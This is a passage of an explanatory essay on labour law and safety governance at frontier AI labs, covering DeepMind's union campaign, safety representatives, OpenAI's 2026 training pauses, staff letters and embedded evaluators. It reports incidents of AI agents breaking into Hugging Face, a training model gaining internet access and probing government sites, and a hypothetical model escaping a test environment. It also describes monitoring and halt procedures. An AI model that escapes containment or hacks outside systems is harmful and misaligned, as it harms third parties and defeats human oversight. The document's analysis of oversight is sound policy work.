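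Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996 already limits such clauses by making a contract term void to the extent that it would prevent a protected disclosure. A researcher who reasonably believed that a model endangered people could report this to Google whatever the contract said. Going to a newspaper is riskier, because the worker must meet further conditions, such as having already raised the problem with the employer. Saying that a military contract is immoral would probably not be protected, because it doesn't reveal a crime, a danger or any other problem the Act lists. The clause was therefore most likely to deter the kind of criticism Liguori wanted to make.

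Liguori told Steinhorn that she had found no other frontier lab with such a restrictive clause. OpenAI also had a lifetime ban until 2024, so her comparison can only apply to current terms. OpenAI presented its clause to people who were leaving, whereas many DeepMind staff had to accept theirs to get the job.

An executive has since told staff that Google does not apply the restriction to former employees. Google then confirmed that it had changed its contracts for new hires so that the ban no longer applies after they leave, although it still seems to apply while they work there. Existing contracts were still unchanged on 5 November. By 1 December, Google was looking to amend those too, according to Steinhorn. Staff had good reason to want the contracts themselves changed, because a future executive could withdraw an informal assurance.

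### The application to the Central Arbitration Committee

On 12 November, the CWU and Unite applied to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), the public body that can require a British employer to recognise a union under Schedule A1 to the Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992.

The CAC first decides whether to accept the application. Among other conditions, at least 10% of the proposed group must belong to the unions, which would be 120 of 1,200 people. Most applications pass this stage, according to the Central Arbitration Committee's *2025/26 Annual Report* (2026).

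The next stage is to settle the bargaining unit, the group of staff for whom the unions would negotiate. If Google and the unions cannot agree on it, the CAC decides. Another CWU case shows how long this can take. The union and the employer of the Wikimedia Foundation's British staff could not agree on whether to include managers. The CAC set a hearing for 29 October and expected to decide by 20 November, according to Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026). Google might well dispute who counts as DeepMind staff or which roles to include.

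If most of the unit already belong to the unions, the CAC can order recognition without a vote. Otherwise it usually holds a ballot. Until April 2026 the unions would have needed a majority of the votes cast and the support of at least 40% of the whole unit, or 480 people out of 1,200. The Employment Rights Act 2025 removed the 40% requirement. If half of the 1,200 voted, 301 votes would now be enough. The organisers still hope that more than half the office will take part, and a high turnout would make it harder for Google to dismiss them as a vocal minority. If the unions lose the ballot, they cannot apply again for substantially the same group for three years.

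The ballot had not been held by 1 December. Staff expected it within months but had no date. According to the employees Steinhorn interviewed, Google had at first argued that unions were undemocratic, but was reluctant to oppose them too strongly after the publicity over Liguori. Stan reported in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (2026) that Google had also agreed to let a third union, Prospect, recruit in its British offices after a new law gave unions a right of access to workplaces. Prospect is not part of the application. Its recruiters might interest more staff in unions, or they might split support between the unions.

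### What Google would have to negotiate

The staff want Google to stop the US and Israeli militaries from using its AI, and to restore its promise not to build weapons or surveillance tools. They also want an independent body to oversee ethics and a right for each employee to refuse to work on a project on moral grounds. This last demand goes well beyond the right to refuse in safety law, because an engineer who declined to improve a targeting system would usually be in no danger.

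Google maintains that a recognised union could not negotiate about any of this. In May it described the request it had turned down as one "to bargain collectively on pay, hours and holiday", according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). Steinhorn reports that Google now argues legally that staff cannot negotiate over which contracts and technologies they work on.

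The statute supports Google. Schedule A1 defines collective bargaining as negotiations about pay, hours and holidays, unless the two sides agree to add other subjects. The CAC cannot add any. If a newly recognised union and the employer cannot agree on how to negotiate, the CAC can impose a legally enforceable procedure, but this only requires the employer to meet the union and consider its claims. Google could consider a pay claim and reject it, and could refuse to discuss the Pentagon at all.

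The unions know about this limit. Before the DeepMind campaign, they launched a wider one for all of Google's British staff, prompted by the mass layoffs of 2023 and complaints about pay and grievance procedures. In November 2025, the CAC published decisions on a joint application by the same two unions concerning Google UK (*CAC Outcome*). Unite's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* asked for recognition on "Pay, Hours & Holidays", and the common questions in its *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched* included whether this was too limiting.

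A voluntary agreement could have covered more than the three subjects in the statute. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) includes the allocation of work, as well as terms of employment, in its list of subjects that collective agreements may cover. An employee's right to turn down military projects would fit under the allocation of work, but Google's choice of customers is much harder to fit anywhere on the list. By refusing voluntary recognition, Google limited the compulsory agenda to the three statutory subjects, although it remains free to discuss others.

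Staff have also considered "research strikes", in which they would stop work likely to significantly improve products such as Gemini. Liguori told Steinhorn that AI companies could not afford strikes, though she did not think one was close. DeepMind's researchers are hard to replace, which gives them unusual leverage.

British law protects a union from being sued over a strike only if the strike concerns a trade dispute, meaning one mainly about matters such as terms of employment or the allocation of work. In *BBC v Hearn* (1977), broadcasting staff threatened to stop a football final from being broadcast to South Africa, in protest at apartheid. The Court of Appeal ruled that this was not a trade dispute. Lord Denning, one of the judges, suggested that it could have become one if the staff had first asked for a contract term excusing them from such broadcasts. Lord Cross, a judge in the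 House of Lords, later doubted that a union could turn a political dispute into an industrial one so easily. If Denning was right, a strike by DeepMind's staff for a right to decline military work would be more likely to be protected than a strike to make Google cancel a contract.

### What a safety representative at DeepMind could inspect

Google's argument about bargaining subjects does not affect safety representatives, because their powers come from a different law. Under the Safety Representatives and Safety Committees Regulations 1977, a union can appoint them if the employer recognises it for negotiations on at least one of a list of matters, which includes terms and conditions of employment. Pay, hours and holidays are such terms, so recognition for them alone is enough. Unite the Union's *Yes to Unite at Google* also tells staff that a recognised union can consult the company about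 health and safety. Google might object that it does not really "recognise" a union if the CAC forced it to, but this seems a weak argument, because the whole purpose of the CAC's order is to require recognition.

The representatives would be useful for some ordinary workplace problems. If an evaluator complained that they could no longer sleep after weeks of checking whether a model would produce graphic violence, a representative could investigate, ask how Google had assessed the risk, and press for shorter shifts or counselling. Representatives could use the same powers to address exhaustion before a product launch or a faulty guard on a robot arm. If Google wanted its engineers to supervise large teams of AI agents, it would have to consult the representatives in good time about how this might affect the engineers' health.

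Suppose the evaluator finds that the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and Google plans to release it anyway. The representative's power to investigate covers hazards at the workplace, but most of the danger from this model is to people elsewhere. Google's duty to consult the representative about new technologies is also limited to their consequences for the employees represented. The representative could raise the issue with management, as any employee could, but Google could reply that the problem was outside the representative's role.

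A model escaping from a test environment would cause a similar difficulty. Representatives may inspect the workplace after certain accidents and "dangerous occurrences" that the employer must report to the authorities. These include crane collapses, explosions and leaks of hazardous substances, but not a model breaking into another company's computers. An incident like the one at OpenAI in July 2026 would therefore not give a representative at DeepMind the right to inspect the workplace.

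Documents offer a more promising route. Representatives have a right to copy any legally required safety record that is relevant to the workplace or to the employees they represent. Under the Management of Health and Safety at Work Regulations 1999, an employer must assess the risks that its business creates for outsiders as well as for its staff, and all but the smallest employers must write down the significant findings. A representative could make the novel argument that a dangerous model is one of these risks, and ask for the assessment. Google could answer that the 1999 Regulations were never meant to cover the release of software, or that the document was not relevant to the employees' safety. It could also treat its test results as separate records that health and safety law does not require it to keep.

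Even if the argument succeeded, the 1977 Regulations would let Google withhold information if releasing it would cause serious commercial harm or be against the interests of national security. The national security exception would probably cover much of Google's work on classified military networks, so the contracts that started the campaign are among the things a safety representative would be least able to examine.

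A representative might still help an employee who was becoming ill from military work. Google would have to take the health complaint seriously and might move the person to another project. This would give one employee something close to the right to refuse work on moral grounds that the campaign wants, but only for medical reasons, and Google could keep the contract.

Two representatives could also require Google to set up a safety committee, and Google could agree to let it discuss dangerous models as well as employees' own safety. Neither the representatives nor the committee would have the authority to stop work. Unlike representatives on British oil platforms, they could not even make a manager report an imminent danger to an inspector.

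### The rules without a union

DeepMind's staff currently have fewer rights than this. Google told Nolan in May that neither DeepMind nor Google UK recognised a union, so the Health and Safety (Consultation with Employees) Regulations 1996 apply. They require Google to consult its employees on the same subjects as the 1977 Regulations, including new technologies. But Google can choose whether to consult staff through representatives they elect or directly, without any representatives.

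Elected representatives under the 1996 rules get paid time off and training. They can raise hazards with the employer and speak for their colleagues when an inspector visits. But they have no right to carry out their own inspections, investigate a colleague's complaint or require a safety committee. An elected representative who heard about the sleepless evaluator could tell management, but would have no legal power to investigate.

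The 1996 rules would also still apply to any staff whom the unions' safety representatives did not cover. If the CAC limited the bargaining unit to product-focused roles, those staff might include many of the researchers who test models. Researchers studying dangerous models might then have no representative with the power to inspect, even though product engineers in the same building would.

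## Who can halt a training run: OpenAI's 2026 pauses and the staff letters

Union recognition would not let Google DeepMind's staff stop a training run. Judging by their published policies, all the frontier labs leave that power to management or to teams that management has chosen. OpenAI used it several times in 2026 and described the pauses in some detail. Staff there and at other labs tried to influence such decisions by signing a public letter or resigning.

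### What OpenAI stopped

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. This requires running the model a huge number of times, so a lab can halt the training by cutting off the model's output. OpenAI did so in July 2026, immediately after its agents broke into Hugging Face. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company halted research runs in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. Staff then reviewed the workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume.

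In the same post, dated 18 August, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen its research systems and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until smaller runs had produced more evidence that the model would behave as intended. Many jobs involving Astra, its next flagship model, had to wait until engineers had moved them to more secure systems. Safety research had priority, which makes sense because pausing it too could delay the solution.

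On 20 September a model in training gained limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. OpenAI investigated the cause and added two independent safeguards. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* called this the second pause in three months, presumably counting the summer's halts as one.

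OpenAI presented these pauses as company decisions and did not name the people who made them. Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). No regulator appears to have ordered the pause. OpenAI set its own conditions for restarting and judged whether it had met them. By contrast, when Norwegian representatives grounded the AW189, Equinor could not resume flights until Havtil agreed.

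Outsiders had trouble keeping track of the pauses. Constantin reports that the 20 House Democrats, in their letter of 29 October, asked OpenAI to keep its most capable models paused until independent oversight was in place. OpenAI later said the September pause had ended four weeks before the letter.

### The written promise to halt

Under its Preparedness Framework, a policy on dangerous abilities, OpenAI had already promised to "halt further development" if a model reached a "Critical" level of risk, until it had specified adequate safeguards, as Fortune (2026) reported in July. This commitment is voluntary. EU law requires frontier labs to have a policy of this kind, but OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with EU and Californian law, mainly covers deployed models. The voluntary policy therefore matters more for models still in training.

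On 7 August OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It tightened security and monitoring and paused many but not all Astra jobs. By 11 September it had launched the model. The new safeguards may have justified the launch. But the promise takes effect only when a model reaches the threshold, and OpenAI decides whether it has. Someone who wants training to continue can therefore dispute the measurement without opposing the promise. Chevron's staff did something similar when they relied on data showing that the pipe at Richmond had years of life left.

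### Who may give the order

Under OpenAI's August rules, some employees have a duty to halt work. When the company's monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

OpenAI's rule is better designed in one respect than the stop-work authority on the Deepwater Horizon, because an unresolved doubt is enough to halt a training run, whereas a worker on the rig had to recognise the danger and persuade others of it. The rule resembles the written shutdown criteria that the Chemical Safety Board recommended after the Richmond fire, but it covers only the most serious alerts and only the teams on call.

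The September incident was an early test. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives OpenAI's timeline. The monitoring system detected the behavior within 15 minutes, and a person began to check it three minutes later. The job stopped two and a half hours later, much longer than the 30 minutes in the August rules, although it is unclear whether the alert was of a type that triggers that time limit.

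OpenAI has since built a central system that can stop a model's output much faster. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, this happens within 35 seconds of "a decision to intervene". The system would not have saved much time in September if staff had spent most of the two and a half hours deciding what to do.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, adds a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before its public release. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model. The company's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of its own leaders, may examine decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, the group recommends safeguards, and senior leadership can approve or reject its recommendations. A panel member who thinks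 a model is too dangerous to release can therefore object, but only leadership or the board can block the release.

None of these published rules appears to give an ordinary employee the right to order a halt or block a review. An engineer who runs a training job can presumably stop it in practice, but would have no stated authority to do so. Any employee may propose that OpenAI disclose an incident publicly, and the advisory group decides if people disagree about whether to publish. This right is useful, but it applies after something has gone wrong.

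OpenAI may be moving towards a stricter test for continuing a run. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, it argued that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". A British platform operator must consult elected representatives when it prepares a safety case, but OpenAI has no such representatives.

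### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Other labs have broadly similar policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists accountability arrangements and conditions for halting development among their shared features, but the details differ.

Under the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in force in 2025, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the main decisions, with oversight from the board. Staff could anonymously report suspected violations of the policy to the officer, and reports about the officer's own conduct could go to the board. Anthropic promised to protect anyone who made a report from retaliation. OpenAI's framework lets employees raise suspected violations through the company's general reporting policy. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, assigned the review of its response plans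 to internal councils and set out no comparable route for staff, who would have to use Google's ordinary channels.

Anthropic's staff therefore had the clearest route for a complaint, but they could use it only to report a breach of the policy. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, as The Next Web later reported. An employee can still say that the company should stop a run, but it is harder to argue that continuing breaches a policy that no longer promises a pause. Bullock and Arnold had raised a similar problem with laws that protect reports of breaches of company policy.

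A lab could also pause training without having promised to. In August, Anthropic argued that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later, Anthropic paused some training, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026).

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

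On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed the Hugging Face breach, AI lab employees published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories that day, all from companies building frontier models. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) put the total above 1,200 by the next day. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni) reports that 394 of the signatories were OpenAI employees.

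These numbers show that concern went well beyond a few dissidents. But senior executives also signed, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, so the letter was not a demand by workers against their managers. The signatories wanted Washington to act, and they took much less risk than the named signatories of the "Right to Warn" letter had two years earlier. OpenAI publicly supported the letter. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the company said AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it.

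The letter changed how companies talked. Jasmine Wang, one of the three researchers OpenAI later fired, coined the term "pacing", which became the industry's preferred word for slowing down. OpenAI used it in the title of its August announcement. The company has also said it will advocate international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop.

It is unknown whether the letter contributed to the August pause. OpenAI attributed the pause to the breach and the early evidence about Astra, and it had begun halting research runs before the letter appeared. The letter may have made a longer pause easier to defend inside the company, but OpenAI had strong reasons to pause anyway, since its agents had just attacked another business.

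### Resigning or staying

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). The Hugging Face attack contributed to the resignation, which drew lawmakers' attention, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

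At a staff meeting around the same time, Altman raised the possibility of a voluntary pause coordinated with rival labs. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) links this to resignations, warnings from former researchers and new disclosures about the agents' behavior. On 12 September Altman also promised outside evaluators more access. Coxon's resignation brought the risks to a much wider audience, but so much happened in the same few weeks that nobody can say how far it influenced Altman's talk of a pause or his promise to evaluators.

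By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when needed, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). The September pause gives that reply some support, but it does not answer the complaint about culture, because a company can halt a run after an alarm and still discourage people from raising doubts beforehand. There is no public evidence that Robinson's departure changed a particular decision.

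Yoshua Bengio, the deep learning pioneer, had endorsed the "Right to Warn" letter. On 8 October he went further in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), urging safety-minded staff to leave the frontier labs.

There is a reasonable case for leaving. Frontier labs compete for a small number of skilled researchers, so losing many of them could slow a lab down and damage its reputation. Researchers who leave can also criticise the company with less to lose, although confidentiality agreements still apply. Staying can become an excuse if a researcher keeps hoping for influence that never comes.

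But an employee can resign only once, and afterwards cannot read next month's test results or object to the next shortcut. The lab also chooses the replacement. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is a fairly concrete example. Members of its safety team help decide whether an alert is false, and if the most cautious of them leave, their colleagues may be quicker to dismiss one. Leaving seems most useful for people who know something important that they can lawfully make public, or who have no say in decisions. Those who can pause a run probably do more good by staying, if they can use that power without fear.

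The firings of Korbak, Balesni and Wang cast doubt on that condition. In their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak and colleagues wrote that people they used to work with had become afraid to speak and no longer knew where the limits were. NPR reports that a research leader at OpenAI told staff the company agreed with the three researchers' recommendations and did not "terminate employees for raising concerns". OpenAI also said that all three had broken its policies more than once. Even if OpenAI is right about the firings, an on-call engineer who doesn't believe it and fears being fired may be more inclined to dismiss an alert as false.

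### Evaluators inside the labs

In November 2026 Amodei, who opposes a general pause, proposed putting some of these decisions under outside control. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines a law that would require frontier labs to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept independent evaluators on site. The government could block a risky training run, and a lab would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one.

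A few evaluators have already started under voluntary agreements. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Anthropic had pledged to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees, and Altman matched that pledge on 12 September. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo will send six people for four months to look for signs that models try to undermine human control, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

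Many safety researchers think this falls far short of what Altman promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of partners but agrees that they lack employee-level access. But Apollo secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so outsiders should at least learn what it could not examine.

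Evaluators and safety representatives both look for dangers that management has missed, but colleagues elect a safety representative, and the law determines what that person may inspect. Under the current pilots, OpenAI chooses the evaluators, negotiates their access and how long they stay, and can decline to renew the arrangement if it dislikes their findings. Amodei's law could remove much of that weakness by making evaluators compulsory, but they would still not answer to the workforce or have a duty to take up an employee's complaint.

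Evaluators also have advantages. They can specialise in testing models and compare labs, and their careers do not depend on promotion at the company they are examining. This makes them more like Queensland's full-time industry representatives than an elected driller on a British platform. They lack the everyday knowledge of people who work on the models, including which tests staff distrust and which warnings a manager has dismissed. They can get much of it by talking to employees, and OpenAI's protocols for the pilots cover such conversations. But employees may be reluctant to talk because of what happened to Korbak, who had been METR's contact inside the company.

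## How labour relations in AI labs differ from those in oil and chemicals

Whether employees will talk to an evaluator or stand for election as a safety representative depends on what they could lose and who would back them. Lab staff differ from oil and chemical workers in both respects.

### Union membership and pay

In the United States, the difference in union membership is small. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members* (2026) estimates that 3.7% of workers in computing and mathematical occupations belonged to a union in 2025, compared with 4.7% in mining, quarrying and oil and gas extraction. The extraction figure comes from a small sample and was 6.6% a year earlier. The rate for nondurable manufacturing, which includes refineries and chemical plants as well as food factories, was 8.2%.

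Labour relations differ far more between countries than between industries. About half of all Norwegian employees belong to a union, and the offshore share is probably higher, whereas few workers on British platforms belonged to one in 1991. In union membership, American rigs resemble San Francisco labs more than they resemble Norwegian rigs. But many American refineries have a union contract, and no frontier lab does.

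Median full-time earnings in 2025 were $2,015 a week in computing occupations and $1,536 in mining, oil and gas. One reason programmers seldom join unions may be that, unlike drillers, they see no obvious pay advantage in membership. In the same survey, union members in construction and extraction jobs earned $1,561 a week and non-members $1,004, while in computing, members earned $1,665 and non-members $2,045. The Bureau of Labor Statistics warns that such comparisons ignore many other differences between the two groups, so they do not show that a union would cut a programmer's pay.

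These medians don't reflect pay at the top of a frontier lab. Curi reported in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (2026) that competition for the most sought-after researchers drove some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025. Only a handful of people earn that much, but many more hold equity that vests over several years. Someone with a $4 million grant that vests evenly over four years would give up $3 million by leaving after one. OpenAI's old exit terms put vested equity at risk too.

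Steinhorn traces the use of stock to keep technology workers content back to Hewlett-Packard in the late 1930s. Stock can also keep a whole organisation from leaving its parent company. The journalist Garrison Lovely recounts in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* that when DeepMind's founders tried to break away from Google in 2017, Google raised salaries and stock awards for them and their staff, and they stayed.

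A lab employee can therefore lose far more money by speaking up than an oil platform worker can, but the larger loss is not always a stronger deterrent. A researcher who already has a million dollars in the bank can forgo another three million more easily than a scaffolder can go without two months' wages.

### Finding another job

A contract worker whom a manager marked "not required back" might struggle to find work anywhere in the North Sea. A well-known AI researcher can often choose between rival labs. Several of these labs are based in California, which generally doesn't enforce contracts that stop people from joining a competitor. According to Steinhorn, Google DeepMind has made no layoffs in years because it worries about losing people.

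Ordinary technology workers have lost much of this security. JS Tan and Clarissa Redwine, two organisers who wrote a book about the industry, date the change to about 2022, when interest rates rose and companies began to cut staff. In Blanc's interview with them, *How Can Tech Workers Defeat the Oligarchy?* (2026), they say organising then declined to perhaps its lowest point in 2024 and early 2025, before AI gave workers new reasons to organise.

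Even researchers with scarce skills could get a bad reputation. One contributor to the online discussion *Unions for AI safety?* warned that if safety-minded people become known for wanting to slow a company down, hiring teams may start to filter them out. Because there are only a few frontier labs, this could have much the same effect as the offshore practice, even if no one kept a blacklist.

Foreign staff who lose their jobs may also have to leave the country. A worker on an H-1B, the main American visa for skilled employees, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find a new sponsor, change to another immigration status or leave. A junior engineer whose last employer says they mishandled confidential information would probably find a new sponsor much harder to secure in that time than a famous researcher would.

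### Contractors

In offshore oil, contractors do much of the most dangerous work, and they made up almost everyone aboard the Deepwater Horizon. Frontier labs' own employees do most of the model training, while contractors do related work such as rating a chatbot's answers. Google may rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers at seven to ten contracting firms, according to The Nation (2025).

Some of these raters see harmful outputs before anyone else but have little of the researchers' bargaining power. Workers at one of the firms, GlobalLogic, began to organise, and the company fired a prominent organiser in February 2025. He complained to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces union law, but according to The Nation, he had little chance of redress because the agency was barely functioning.

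Security guards may have the strongest union of any workers at American AI labs. About 14,000 security officers at the Californian offices of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Salesforce authorised a strike in September 2026, according to The News International's *14,000 security workers at OpenAI, Anthropic authorize strike* (2026). They work for staffing agencies such as Allied Universal and Securitas. Their union could put pressure on the labs, but guards see no more of a training run than caterers on an oil platform see of the well.

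### Belief in the company's mission

Many frontier labs began as idealistic research groups, and some of their staff joined because they thought a careful company should build powerful AI before a careless one did. Few people take a job on an oil platform out of a similar sense of mission. At a lab, believing in the mission can make criticism feel like disloyalty. A DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that Anthropic's staff were especially devoted to their chief executive and mission, but that some of them were becoming interested in organising, partly because they worried about the company's governance.

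Belief in a mission also gives employees a standard to hold the company to. Curi reports that when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and criticised its safety practices, several colleagues still at the company publicly endorsed his concerns. British offshore workers in the 1990s would hardly have dared to do that. Their criticism usually reached the public through researchers who did not name them.

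### Who bears the danger

A safety representative on an oil platform who argues for delaying a dangerous job is trying to protect their own life and the lives of the colleagues they live with. A refinery worker shares the danger with the neighbouring towns, as the Richmond fire showed.

If an AI model helped someone start an epidemic, the lab employees who developed it would be in roughly the same danger as everyone else, but they would have gained far more from its release.

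Suppose that releasing a model early adds $1 million to a researcher's equity and creates a one in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone. The US Department of Transportation has valued preventing one death at about $13 million when assessing safety rules. By that measure, the added risk to the researcher's life is equivalent to a loss of about $1,300, so a purely selfish researcher would favour the release. Across 8 billion people, the same risk amounts to 800,000 expected deaths. The equity gain and the probability are invented, but the expected harm to the public would still far exceed the expected harm to the researcher under most plausible figures.

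Many researchers have signed letters or resigned, which shows that they are not purely selfish. Self-interest would matter more in a union or safety committee, because those bodies exist to serve their members. In an older debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Could unions be an underrated driver for AI safety policy?*, one participant predicted that unions at AI companies would want their employers to commercialise aggressively, much as fossil fuel unions have interests that diverge from society's. Oil workers have fought hard for safer platforms, but they have probably not fought as hard to limit oil's effect on the climate, because they share that harm with everyone and earn their living from oil. The risk from a frontier model is often more like the risk from climate change than the risk from an unsafe platform.

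Another participant replied that managers have even worse incentives, because a company takes most of the profit from a powerful system while everyone shares the risk. Workers without stock gain less from faster development and might lose their jobs to automation. This argument applies well to the contractors who rate outputs, but less well to researchers with large equity grants. A third participant had spoken to some lab employees and thought they worried less about safety than their managers did. The sample was small, and the conversations took place before more than a thousand lab employees signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter. Still, representatives elected by a lab's whole staff would not necessarily be more cautious than its executives.

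### Refusing a task under American law

American law gives workers more protection when the danger is to themselves than when it is to other people. The leading case on the right to refuse dangerous work, *Whirlpool v. Marshall* (1980), arose after two maintenance workers at an Ohio appliance factory refused to climb onto a wire screen about 20 feet above the floor. A colleague had fallen through it to his death less than two weeks earlier. Their foreman sent them home without pay for the rest of the shift, and the company put written reprimands in their files.

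The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the federal rule that protected them. The rule lets workers refuse a task if they reasonably believe that it poses a real danger of death or serious injury to them and there is no time to get an inspector. Where possible, they must first ask the employer to fix the problem. The rule gives workers no stop-work authority because, as the Court pointed out, it does not let them order the employer to fix the hazard or clear other people out of its way.

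If a lab tells an engineer to start a training run while its monitoring system is down, starting the run puts the engineer in no more danger than anyone else. The engineer could argue that an escaped model threatens everyone, including them, but would probably struggle to show a danger of death so immediate that no inspector could arrive in time. The federal workplace safety agency also has no inspectors for training runs.

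### Acting together

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 also protects most private-sector workers, with or without a union, when they act together for "mutual aid or protection". In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), seven machinists with no union walked out of a bitterly cold workshop after its furnace broke down. The Supreme Court ruled that the company could not fire them for it.

The machinists were protesting about their own conditions. In a 2004 case, nurses had called a state hotline about excessive heat in a nursing home in Orchard Park, New York. The NLRB ruled that the Act did not protect the call, because the nurses had made it to help the residents and not to improve their own working conditions. According to Law360's *NLRB Atty. OKs Microsoft's Gaza Protest Firings*, an NLRB attorney recently advised, similarly, that Microsoft could lawfully fire two employees who had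 organised a protest at its headquarters against the war in Gaza, because the protest lacked a clear enough link to their work.

Lab engineers would have a fairly strong case if they stopped work because exhausted on-call colleagues were missing alerts, but a much weaker one if they stopped because the model might help a stranger build a weapon. A well-advised group would therefore present its safety complaint as one about hours, staffing or the risk of being blamed for an accident. That would sometimes be honest, but it draws attention away from the most serious danger.

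In *NLRB v. Local Union No. 1229* (1953), the Supreme Court let a television station fire technicians for disloyalty after they handed out leaflets attacking its programmes without mentioning their labour dispute. Lab staff who publicly called their company's model dangerous could face the same argument, unless they tied the criticism to their working conditions or a whistleblower law applied.

### Managers, supervisors and committees

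The Act also excludes supervisors, which leaves out many of the people whose views on a training run would count most. A supervisor is someone who uses independent judgment to hire, discipline or responsibly direct other employees, or to exercise certain other powers over them. Having "lead" in their title does not by itself make a researcher a supervisor. An engineer who directs 50 AI agents should not count as one either, because the agents are not employees.

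The courts also exclude managerial employees, who make company policy or have real discretion in carrying it out. In *NLRB v. Yeshiva University* (1980), the Supreme Court put Yeshiva's professors in this category because they effectively decided what the university taught, to whom and how. Senior researchers who choose what to train, or who sit on a panel that reviews releases, might meet the same test. Researchers with more control over dangerous decisions may therefore have less protection when they jointly object to one.

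A lab that wanted to create a safety committee without a union would face a different obstacle, because the National Labor Relations Act forbids employers to dominate a "labor organization". The term includes any committee where employees deal with management over conditions of work. Congress wanted to stop companies from setting up unions they controlled to keep out independent ones. In 1993 the NLRB applied the ban to several safety committees at a DuPont chemical plant in New Jersey, where managers controlled the committees and could veto their proposals. Some of those committees may have been useful, but DuPont had bypassed the union its workers had chosen.

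A lab might avoid the ban by limiting its committee to the dangers its models pose to the public, because those are arguably not conditions of work. The committee would then have to leave out on-call hours and staffing, even though these affect whether anyone responds to an alert. A lab could also give the committee authority to make decisions. In a 2001 case about a Crown Cork & Seal can factory, the NLRB accepted employee teams that made production and safety decisions, because they were exercising management's powers and not negotiating with it. A staff committee that could halt a training run might be lawful for the same reason, although its members might then count as managers.

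### An unreliable enforcer

All these rules depend heavily on the NLRB. In April 2026 its leaders knew they had too few staff but made complaints harder to file instead of asking for more people, according to Boyle in *Trump's NLRB Doesn't Want to Investigate Worker Complaints* (2026). The Board has since regained enough members to issue decisions, and its Republican majority has begun to overturn precedents. The first one it overturned had given workers some leeway for outbursts during otherwise protected action, according to Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*.

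Lab employees who test an unsettled point of law could get a ruling that leaves all workers in their position worse off. OnLabor's *Stanford RAs Withdraw Their Union Petition Amid Threat to Columbia* reports that a group of student workers at Stanford withdrew a union petition while the 2016 decision that gave such workers bargaining rights at private universities was under threat.

The agency's lawyers have also dropped an argument that might have helped researchers who wanted to threaten to resign together. An earlier general counsel had argued that overly broad non-compete agreements were generally unlawful, partly because they discouraged such threats. Her successor withdrew the memo containing this argument, according to the law firm Perkins Coie (2026). The change matters less in California, where most non-compete agreements are already void.

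### Too comfortable or too scarce

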